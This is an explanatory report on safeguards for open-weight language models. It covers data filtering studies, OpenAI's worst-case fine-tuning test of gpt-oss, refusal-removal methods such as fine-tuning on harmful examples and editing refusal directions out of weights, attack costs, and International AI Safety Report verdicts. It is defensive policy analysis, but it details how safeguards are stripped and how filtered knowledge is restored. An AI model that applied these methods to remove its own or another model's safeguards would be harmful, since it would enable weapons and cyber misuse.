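Researchers have to train a model from scratch to learn what it would be like without certain documents, and few can afford to. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights. Each full training run took about 15,600 hours of chip time, and their computing contract cost $476,000. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of English web text, then on 50 billion tokens of richer material that included scientific papers and practice questions.

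They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and built a filter with two stages:

1. **A list of keywords.** A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, picked out technical terms from papers on the subject, and the researchers kept 6,178 of them. Any document with at least two of these terms went on to the next stage. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks.
2. **A classifier.** A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read whatever the keywords had caught and scored how likely it was to be hazardous. The filter removed documents that scored above a threshold.

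Searching for keywords takes very little compute, and the classifier had to read only a small part of the data. Building the filter and running it on the full dataset took 2.62 × 10²⁰ calculations, about 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train a model.

O'Brien and colleagues focused on two versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keywords flagged, which was 8.42% of the web documents, or about 35 million. The weak filter handled the web text the same way but used the classifier on the final 50 billion tokens, where it removed about half as many documents as the strong filter. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

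### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, which Tamirisa and colleagues had also used for TAR. They found that the questions were too easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and three other models got at least half the answers right without seeing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly this way. They also made a version that hides the list of options, in which the model has to assign a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong ones.

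| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options shown, the strong filter removed only part of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing:

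(43.0 − 35.4) ÷ (43.0 − 25) ≈ 42%

The rest may come from knowledge that filtering missed or from skill at choosing between options. General ability hardly changed, whereas TAR reduced it by about ten points.

Even the unfiltered model was fairly weak. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size with far more training, scored 64.6% on the same questions with the answer options shown. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep knowledge of a subject out of a fairly weak model. A stronger model might infer more of the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

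### Fine-tuning the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers related to biological threats. They went through the papers twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They repeated the attack four times in two forms. For comparison, they attacked models protected by circuit breaking, the form of representation rerouting that had performed best in tests by Che and colleagues. They left out TAR because it took a lot of compute and was delicate.

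The filtered models were much more resistant. They also withstood fine-tuning on harmless material, which RepNoise and TAR had not. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change.

The attack was long by the standards of the field but tiny next to the original training:

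305,000,000 ÷ 550,000,000,000 ≈ 0.055%

The attack used one token for every 1,800 tokens of training, and only half of its text was distinct because it went through the text twice. Each training step used 128 times as much text as an attack step, so comparing the attack's 10,000 steps with the roughly 131,000 steps of training overstates its size, at nearly 8% of training.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single chip and costs about $50, if the attacker already has the text. They treat the 10,000 training steps as roughly enough to restore the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present them as the amount of training their models can resist.

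O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning, since anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They have more hope that the text will be hard to find. The WMDP collections and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect genuinely dangerous material to be harder to assemble. But the papers in their own attack came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so much of the expense lies in knowing which papers to choose.

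The University of Oxford quoted Casper, a co-author, as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This goes further than the evidence, because the researchers tested one kind of text and one size of model, and they write that other attacks would probably work better than theirs.

### What "10 times more effectively" compares

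According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering works "10 times more effectively" than defences added after training. The quantity behind this is the amount of harmful fine-tuning that a model can take before the safeguard fails. O'Brien and colleagues write that earlier defences consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer, while their models held out for up to 10,000. That makes "10 times" a cautious figure for the number of steps, but an attacker has other costs too:

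cost of an attack = D + p × n

Here n is the number of steps, p is the price of each step, and D is what the attacker spends on finding suitable text and learning how to use it. If 10,000 steps cost $50, p is half a cent. Raising n from 500 to 10,000 then raises the computing bill from $2.50 to $50, an increase that would deter almost no one who was willing to pay $2.50.

Filtering may have more effect on D. Reversing ordinary unlearning takes so few examples that D is close to zero, but an attacker may need thousands of well-chosen papers to restore what a filter has removed. The extra cost is less than the price of a restaurant meal if somebody has already posted a suitable collection online, but filtering could raise the cost of an attack far more than tenfold if the attacker has to hire experts to choose the papers.

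The risk depends on how many people try to misuse a model, how many of them succeed and how much damage they do. For the risk to fall tenfold, nine out of ten would-be attackers would have to give up or fail, assuming they would all have done similar damage. As an invented example, if 100 people would attack a model when the attack costs $2.50 and 95 of them would still do it at $50, making the attack 20 times more expensive reduces the risk by only 5%.

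Casper worked on both the Report and the experiment, but researchers elsewhere have since found a similar ratio.

### Dangerous text in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by writing 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper, and asking the models each question with and without the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Models that can search the web have the same weakness, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives it as a reason not to rely on filtering alone.

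Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely solved this problem, because it disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. But no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is persuasive when the answer is a single fact, but less so when the user needs to combine dozens of technical papers that he doesn't understand. People now give AI models this kind of work.

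The weakness could be useful for closed models. A company could train its model without dangerous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database and connect the two only for researchers it trusts.

### Knowledge and habits

Filtering works well for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It works less well against toxic language or a willingness to help with crimes. Two other groups, led by Maini and by Li, had removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that models trained on what remained were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data.

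O'Brien and colleagues examined two of Maini's models, each with 1.7 billion weights. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the other, and considerably more likely to comply with a harmful request after a prompt full of examples. In their view, this is because an insult or an agreeable answer requires no special facts. A model can pick up the habit from a few examples, and may learn to avoid it better if its training included some bad behaviour. Filtering would therefore do little to stop a model from writing threatening messages, but it might well stop one from explaining a laboratory method.

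In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject filtered out of its training data. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology. They had another AI model rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then mixed the results into the last part of training. This gave little or no extra protection and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. They suspect the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

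### What a filter gets wrong

The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged 98% of the hazardous documents in a test, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share was probably higher on the open web, because hazardous documents are rarer there than in the test, where they made up more than a third of the documents.

Another filter removed a web document only if the classifier rated it more likely to be hazardous than not. That filter removed 0.94% of documents, while the strong filter removed 8.42%. If the classifier was right, about eight in nine of the documents that the strong filter removed were probably harmless. The strong filter's keywords included "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccines", so it could easily have removed an ordinary article about Covid vaccination.

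This loss hardly showed up in the general tests, which mostly cover school and college subjects and common sense. A virologist using the model for research would be far more likely to notice it. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the removal may have effects that standard tests miss, and expect better classifiers to reduce the problem. The 2026 Report also lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles.

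Filters also miss some hazardous text, and a model may learn from even a small amount. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. A list of English keywords would catch few hazardous papers in other languages, and *Deep Ignorance* did not test filtering in those languages because its web text was in English.

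Cyberattacks are probably a harder subject to filter than biology. Advanced virology has its own vocabulary and appears in relatively few documents, but writing a program that attacks a computer takes the same languages, tools and reasoning as writing one that tests or repairs it. Removing everything that could help a hacker would make the model a poor programmer, and programming is one of the main things customers pay for. If the developer removed only explicit guides to hacking, the model could still learn much of the underlying skill from ordinary code. *Deep Ignorance* offers no evidence on whether filtering between these two extremes would work, because O'Brien and colleagues gave their classifier documents about cybersecurity as examples of text to keep.

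### Finer filters and resistance at larger sizes

Removing a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph also discards its harmless text. Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's ability in biology, the most closely related subject. In one version, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker and never trained the model to predict it. For the same loss of medical ability, this reduced the model's ability in biology less than removing whole documents did.

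They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and measured the effect as a slowdown. If C is the computing power spent on a filtered model, and C₀(L) is what an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error L on medical text, then:

slowdown = C ÷ C₀(L)

The slowdown grew with model size. For the largest model, it was more than 7,000-fold with token filtering and about 30-fold with document filtering. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. Rathi and Radford also report that filtering was ten times more robust to harmful fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method, which matches the ratio in the 2026 Report.

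The figure of 7,000 describes how far behind the filtered model is on the day of its release. It does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times the effort to help it catch up. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured that effort directly. They trained models of up to 1.03 billion weights, again with medicine as the stand-in, and counted how much text from PubMed each needed before it could predict medical writing as well as an unfiltered model. Their results for the largest size were:

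| Safeguard | Medical text needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 |
| Document filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens | 20.4 |

A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, is about 0.0005% of the text that Glarou and Jaggi used for training. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.055%, a share more than 100 times as large. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies measured the attack's success. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by learning their vocabulary and style, which happens quickly, while the facts needed to pass an exam may take longer to learn. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also smaller. Even so, their result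 is a reason not to quote one figure for how well filtering in general resists attack.

The last row of the table describes Glarou and Jaggi's own method, which uses some of the removed documents instead of throwing them all away. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the program takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. In simplified form, it replaces θ with:

θ + cη∇L_F(θ)

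This is the ordinary training step with the sign reversed. L_F is the error on the removed medical documents, and c multiplies the step size, by five in most experiments and by three in the largest model. The ordinary steps in between repair most of the accidental damage to other subjects, but some damage to biology remained, as it did with every method tested.

Glarou and Jaggi also found that document filtering was no harder to undo in larger models. Filtering left a larger model further behind, as Rathi and Radford had found, but undoing it took 0.13 million tokens for the smallest model and 0.10 million for the largest, even though the largest had trained on about nine times as much text. Undoing suppression did take more text as models grew, rising from 0.39 million tokens to 2.09 million. Glarou and Jaggi caution that even 2.09 million tokens is a small amount of text, and that the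 trend may not hold for larger models or for genuinely dangerous subjects.

Other work in 2026 used somewhat larger models. Maiwald and colleagues cite Roland and colleagues, who saw the effect of filtering grow in language models of up to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues were also working on an alternative, in which training gathers the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the network. The developer deletes that part before release but can keep the complete model for trusted users. None of these trials used a language model larger than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and leading open-weight models are many times that size.

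### Filtering in biological models

Some AI models learn from biological data much as a chatbot learns from text. A protein language model, for example, learns from the amino acid sequences of proteins and can help predict what a mutation will do. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and filtering the training data has been their preferred safeguard. Evo 2's developers trained it on DNA but left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. For the open version of ESM3, the developers removed many viral proteins from the training data.

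The evidence that filtering has a lasting effect is weak. Wei and colleagues reported in October 2025 that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the knowledge that filtering had kept out of models. Black and colleagues improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities by fine-tuning it on the viral genomes that had been left out of its training data. But nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare against, so they could not say how much of the lost ability they had recovered.

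Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. As size increased, the models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the others at predicting the effects of viral mutations. Both groups improved equally on other proteins.

Filtering protected against some virus families more than others. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest filtered model's loss in one test. In another test, predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly got worse. An average over all viruses can therefore look reassuring even when the filter has done little about a particular virus.

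Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the viral proteins they had left out, which restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size. Larger models needed more computing power, but the most expensive one, with 3 billion weights, took only 12 to 20 hours of chip time, which cost $47 to $79.

The price of the attack is close to the estimate for *Deep Ignorance*, but the attacker has an easier job. Maiwald and colleagues took their protein sequences from a public database that labels them by species, so anyone can download the sequences missing from the training data, already sorted. No comparable public collection of weapons instructions has been reported. Filtering therefore looks more promising for chatbots than for specialised biological models, at least until someone assembles such a collection.

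### Which developers filter

Filtering was already common among large developers when research on its durability appeared. Rathi and Radford say that most leading companies do some basic filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI also did so for gpt-oss. But O'Brien and colleagues found that no company that mentioned filtering said precisely what or how much it had removed, what method it had used, or how it had checked the results. Customers and governments therefore cannot tell whether a company used something like the strong filter or only deleted a few obvious documents.

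*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes data filtering as the safeguard currently hardest to remove from a released model. It recommends that developers share filters for material on weapons and child sexual abuse, which would save smaller companies from building their own and let outsiders check for mistakes. But an attacker could also use a shared filter to find and collect the dangerous documents it was built to remove. O'Brien and colleagues published the code for their filter but withheld the documents it had removed.

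## August 2025: OpenAI tests gpt-oss in its worst modified form

By the summer of 2025, nobody had published a safeguard that could withstand for long a determined person with a model's weights. A developer can therefore remove the safeguards itself, train the model to be as dangerous as possible, and measure what it can do, much as Lermen and colleagues had urged in 2023. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019, before releasing them in August 2025.

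### The models and their safeguards

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 117 billion weights and the smaller one 21 billion, but each uses only about 4 or 5 billion per token. OpenAI also compressed most of the weights, so the larger model runs on a single high-end chip and the smaller one on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Both work only with text, reason at length before answering, and can browse the web or run code if the user connects those tools. On general tests, the larger model comes close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time.

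OpenAI filtered hazardous material, particularly on biology, out of the pre-training data, reusing a filter from GPT-4o. It then trained the models to refuse harmful requests, and they resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini did. OpenAI did not claim that the refusals would survive fine-tuning by a determined attacker.

### How OpenAI modified the model

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) ran the test on the larger gpt-oss model as OpenAI employees and describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

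OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. Removing refusals only uncovers what a model can already do, so OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss more capable in two fields.

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while reasoning and gave it specialist questions from public and internal collections. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver finds a hidden piece of text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

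### What the modified models could do

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a level called "High". In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices enough help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had placed o3, its strongest reasoning model that spring, below this level, and had treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High. Wallace and colleagues therefore used o3 as a yardstick, along with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. Their main biology results were:

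| What the questions test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Higher | Lower | About the same |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Lower | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
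| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Higher than all three |

The first row is the best argument for this kind of test. Before modification, gpt-oss scored about zero on those questions because it refused to answer them, but afterwards it outscored the experts. A developer that tested only the unmodified model would have recorded only the first score.

The 80% in the second row is the score from using the experts' most common answer to each question. Every model beat 63%, the score of a strong individual expert. The modified model was weakest at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed, even after training aimed at that skill.

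SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web access.

The cybersecurity training achieved little. The modified model scored three points below o3 on professional challenges, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated attacks on a computer network without help. The paper reports some success with hints, while the model card reports none. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it failed mostly for general reasons such as wasting time, misusing tools and giving up too early.

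OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the modified models had not reached High in either field.

### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI showed its method to the researcher Daniel Kang, SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

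METR (2025), which had made 17 of the recommendations, published its own account. It was particularly concerned about the test based on published laboratory procedures. o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using, so this one seemed especially important in keeping a model below High. In response, OpenAI trained the model on procedures into which o3 had inserted errors, and corrected a version of the test that had been overstating scores. It also based the new test on unpublished procedures, so a model could not have seen the answers online.

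OpenAI turned down a proposal to let the model make several attempts on every test and pick the best one, because it expected little gain. It also rejected one reviewer's suggestion to drop the published procedures from its criteria, saying that dropping them would leave a major gap.

METR's most important request was for clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR counted this request as only partly met. It counted eight of its recommendations as adopted, while OpenAI counted nine.

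OpenAI considered only suggestions from the review that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account for approval. It says it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

### Does the test justify the release?

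The test covers only the modifications OpenAI tried, and somebody may later find a more effective one. That matters less if the modified model fell far short of the High threshold, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did because OpenAI has not published the threshold.

There are good reasons to think that OpenAI's effort matched that of most attackers. It used its own best training methods, and few criminals have anything similar. The budget it imagined was also large. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours, so at an assumed price of $2 an hour:

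2,100,000 × $2 = $4.2 million

A hypothetical attacker with a seven-figure budget could therefore spend about as much computing time modifying the model as OpenAI spent on that training run. OpenAI did not say what its own experiments had cost, but told its reviewers that estimates would come later.

Wallace and colleagues also list possible shortcomings in their work. Their training dataset was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. METR mentions a case that OpenAI left out of its scenario. A biology company could retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and then publish the new weights, and a criminal could use that version without paying for any of the training.

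The evidence on filtering is ambiguous. Besides applying the filter, OpenAI had roughly halved several of its biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals of gpt-oss and o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved, and compared the two models. They found that gpt-oss did no worse at biology than its general ability would predict, and suggest that an attacker may therefore gain little by training it on more biology. Casper and colleagues cite the same result as an example of filtering not working. However, the comparison tests the halving of ordinary biology data, which is much milder than the near-complete removal in *Deep Ignorance*, and it provides little evidence about the documents that the filter removed entirely.

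The risk from later tools is harder to rule out. Wallace and colleagues tried several additions that an attacker might use. Having many copies of the model vote on an answer did not help in biology. In cybersecurity, neither choosing the best of several next steps nor training on solutions from a stronger model raised scores by more than four points. But many of the cybersecurity failures came from poor planning, which better software around a model can help with. Wallace and colleagues cite work in which programs that divide a task among several agents improved results. The modified biology model also looks things up online, so it can use whatever people publish after its release.

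An attacker can also get more from the same weights by trying repeatedly. For the main cybersecurity score, the model had 12 tries at each challenge. Extrapolating from the results, Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live system, but they are practical for someone searching public code for flaws on a private computer.

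The comparison models also need to be acceptable themselves. OpenAI had judged o3 safe to offer as a hosted service, which it could monitor and withdraw. Nobody can monitor or withdraw gpt-oss, so a capability tolerable in o3 may be less tolerable in an open-weight model.

In the open-weight comparison, OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do at their worst. The omission probably makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over them than it was, which is the safer direction for an error. But it also leaves unknown how dangerous the rivals were, so matching them is not very reassuring.

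The comparison also depended on timing, and the same weights would have counted as a larger advance if OpenAI had released them earlier. OpenAI at first compared the modified gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the testing, and OpenAI then concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

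Wallace and colleagues share the concern that small increases can add up, and write that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They also expect that even small open-weight models may reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace. Their test seems to measure the danger in August 2025 fairly well, but it is weaker evidence of what people will do with the same weights several years later.

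### What the 2026 Report took from the case

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers the test in one sentence. It lists tamper-resistant training, data filtering and defences against jailbreaks, says OpenAI used some of these in gpt-oss, and adds that OpenAI reported its adversarially fine-tuned versions "did not reach high capability thresholds".

OpenAI removed the model's refusals before measuring anything, so the result mainly reflects the limits of the model's ability and does not show that the safeguards held. Filtering may have contributed to those limits, but OpenAI did not isolate its effect.

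The sentence appears under the heading "Evidence gaps", and the writers then caution that bad actors can disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples and that it is still hard to evaluate how robust safeguards are. They do not endorse OpenAI's conclusion or say that the release was safe, and they leave out the comparisons with o3 and the open-weight rivals. Elsewhere in the section, however, they say that developers of open-weight models need to do additional testing because people can fine-tune the models, which comes close to recommending OpenAI's method.

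### Larger models have more to hide

Few developers can spend as much on a test as OpenAI. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* offers a cheaper one, which removes a model's refusals but does not try to add new abilities. It estimates effective dangerous capability, E, as:

E = A × c

Here A is the share of WMDP questions the model answers correctly, and c is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The "safety gap" is the increase in E when someone removes the safeguards.

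The toolkit's developers at FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the stripped ones complied with up to 95%. Using these round figures for the smallest and largest models:

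- **With safeguards:** 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03, and 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04.
- **Without safeguards:** 0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 0.52, and 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

The small and large models look almost equally safe with their safeguards in place, but the large model is considerably more dangerous without them. The researchers found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models.

Two methods removed the safeguards. The first, fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 points. The second needs no training. It finds the pattern in a model's internal representations that leads to a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. This left the quality of answers almost unchanged.

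E is a rough measure because guessing earns 25% on WMDP, so a compliant model with no relevant knowledge would still score about 0.24. The models also had only ordinary safeguards. Even so, E's growth with model size is a good reason to repeat these tests for each larger model instead of relying on results from a small one.

### What other developers report

Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports and model cards of ten widely downloaded text models released in 2025, choosing one model or family from each organisation. They also looked at six image and video generators, mostly ones that people commonly use for deepfakes. They counted how many documents mentioned each kind of safety measure:

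| Measure | Text models (of 10) | Image and video models (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Safer training data | 6 | 2 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 | 0 |
| Tests after tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Methods for tracing models | 0 | 0 |

Casper and colleagues stress that developers may have done more than they reported. The count also doesn't measure quality, and a mention of safer training data could be a single sentence. The survey left out the separate filters that some companies, including Alibaba and IBM, released to run alongside their models.

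Leaving out tamper-resistant training is understandable, since the published methods work poorly and damage the model. Leaving out tampering tests is harder to excuse, because a basic test needs only a few dozen examples and some computing time, and the developer already has the weights. A company may skip the tests because a bad result would be awkward if it wants to release the model anyway.

### Auditors and staged release

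The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that developers give auditors full access before a release. An auditor with the weights could fine-tune the model itself instead of trusting the developer's choice of attack. METR's review of gpt-oss was more limited. METR began with a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a modified o4-mini, and commented on the method without running its own attack.

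The 2026 Report also mentions staged release, in which a developer gives access to progressively larger groups. The developer might start with selected testers, then offer the model through an API that allows fine-tuning, and then publish the weights only if nothing alarming has happened. Until it publishes them, it can still decide not to. Staged release should reveal accidents and common kinds of misuse well, but a patient criminal can wait for the weights.

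Casper and colleagues discuss more technical stages, in which a developer could publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own servers, so that nobody else can run the whole model alone. This slows the model down, because the two parts have to communicate constantly, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but existing systems can handle only tens of millions of weights, about a thousandth of the number in the smaller gpt-oss model.

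### The open releases of 2026

Casper and colleagues, whose survey runs to October 2025, knew of no leading open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. Governments have published their own tests of some of the main 2026 releases. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed US models. UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks and simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

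These assessments cover cyber capabilities and do not show whether the developers ran worst-case tests before release. But the testers have no product to sell, which is an advantage.

There is also no agreed standard for worst-case testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover malicious fine-tuning, but that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Developers must still decide for themselves how much to spend on a test, which attacks to try and what result would stop the release.

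## November 2025 to December 2026: the later verdicts and the closing capability gap

By November 2025, the new filtering results and OpenAI's gpt-oss test were available. The second Key Update still concluded that techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models "remain immature".

The International AI Safety Report judged that filtering training data withstood misuse better than unlearning, but doubted that a developer could find every harmful document in a dataset large enough to train a leading model.

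Closed models had problems too. According to the developers' own figures, attackers who had ten tries could get past a new model's safeguards about half the time. Developers of closed models respond with "defence in depth", which means putting several imperfect safeguards one behind another. Suppose that safety training, filters and monitoring each stop 90% of harmful attempts, and that each fails independently of the others. The share that gets past all three is:

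0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Suppose one attempt in ten gets past a model's safety training, and a host's other safeguards reduce that to one in a thousand. On a private computer only the safety training remains, so one attempt in ten succeeds, and nearly all succeed once somebody has fine-tuned the refusals away. The true difference is probably smaller, because real safeguards often fail together, and the Key Update cites research in which attackers broke several layers. Bengio and colleagues count better layering as progress in the 2026 edition, but most of that progress does not apply to models that people run themselves.

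The Key Update also reports that models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Someone who alters an open-weight model for one bad purpose may therefore pass on a model that is harmful in ways they never intended.

### The verdict of February 2026

In Section 3.4 of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that the safeguards on open-weight models are "much easier to remove", that people can use the models without oversight, and that nobody can reverse a release. In the chapter on safeguards, they add that there are "fundamental limitations" to how well anyone can safeguard or monitor these models. This is a stronger claim than the one in the Key Update, because a fundamental limit will remain even if an immature technique improves with time.

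They are less sure how well the technical defences work in practice, and list this as a key evidence gap. Laboratory tests show how much effort it takes to break such defences, but not how many would-be criminals give up as a result. Finding out would require comparing the misuse of protected and unprotected models, but most of that misuse happens on computers nobody monitors.

The writers leave it to policymakers to decide whether some open-weight models should face extra requirements, such as stricter testing before release, or receive exemptions, for example from reporting rules. They say the decision is hard because abilities can appear unpredictably, and a government has to judge a model's dangers before its release reveals them. The same abilities also serve both medicine and crime, and these uses are hard to tell apart once the weights are public.

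### Who answers for a modified model

Bengio and colleagues also say it is unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harm. Suppose a company publishes a model, a hobbyist removes its refusals and posts the result, a hosting firm rents out access to the modified version, and a customer uses it for fraud. The customer is to blame but may be impossible to trace. The other three all helped make the fraud possible, but only the hosting firm was in a position to notice what the customer was doing.

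Making the company liable for every altered copy would discourage useful releases as well as dangerous ones. If only the customer is liable, the other three have little reason to be careful. Licences don't settle the matter either. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were put to Chinese military use, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, focuses on what developers do before release. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the Code acknowledges that misuse of open weights is hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to build in safeguards, document the model clearly and warn the businesses that build on it. A court could use such a standard to decide whether a developer had been careless, but it would be less help in judging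 a hobbyist or a hosting firm.

### How the editions compare

The table leaves out the first Key Update, which dealt with capabilities.

| Edition | Removing safeguards | Undoing a release | Marginal risk | Technical progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Users can get round any model's safeguards "with relative ease" | No practical way to erase a model from the market | A comparison in passing | Unlearning often fails to work robustly |
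| January 2025 | Easier with open models than closed ones | No way to roll back all copies | A definition | Remedies "still emerging" |
| November 2025 | Fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning | Not in the open-weight passage | Not in the open-weight passage | Filtering is more robust, but techniques "remain immature" |
| February 2026 | Much easier with open models | Release is irreversible | "One approach"; small increases can add up | Developers have begun to use the techniques, with uncertain results |

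The judgement on irreversibility has hardly changed since 2024, but it has moved from a brief passage to a headline finding. The judgement on safeguard removal has become stronger, and since January 2025 the International AI Safety Report has said that open weights make the problem worse.

They have also become more cautious about marginal risk. Their view of the technical remedies has improved, almost entirely because of filtering, while the evidence on unlearning has become more discouraging.

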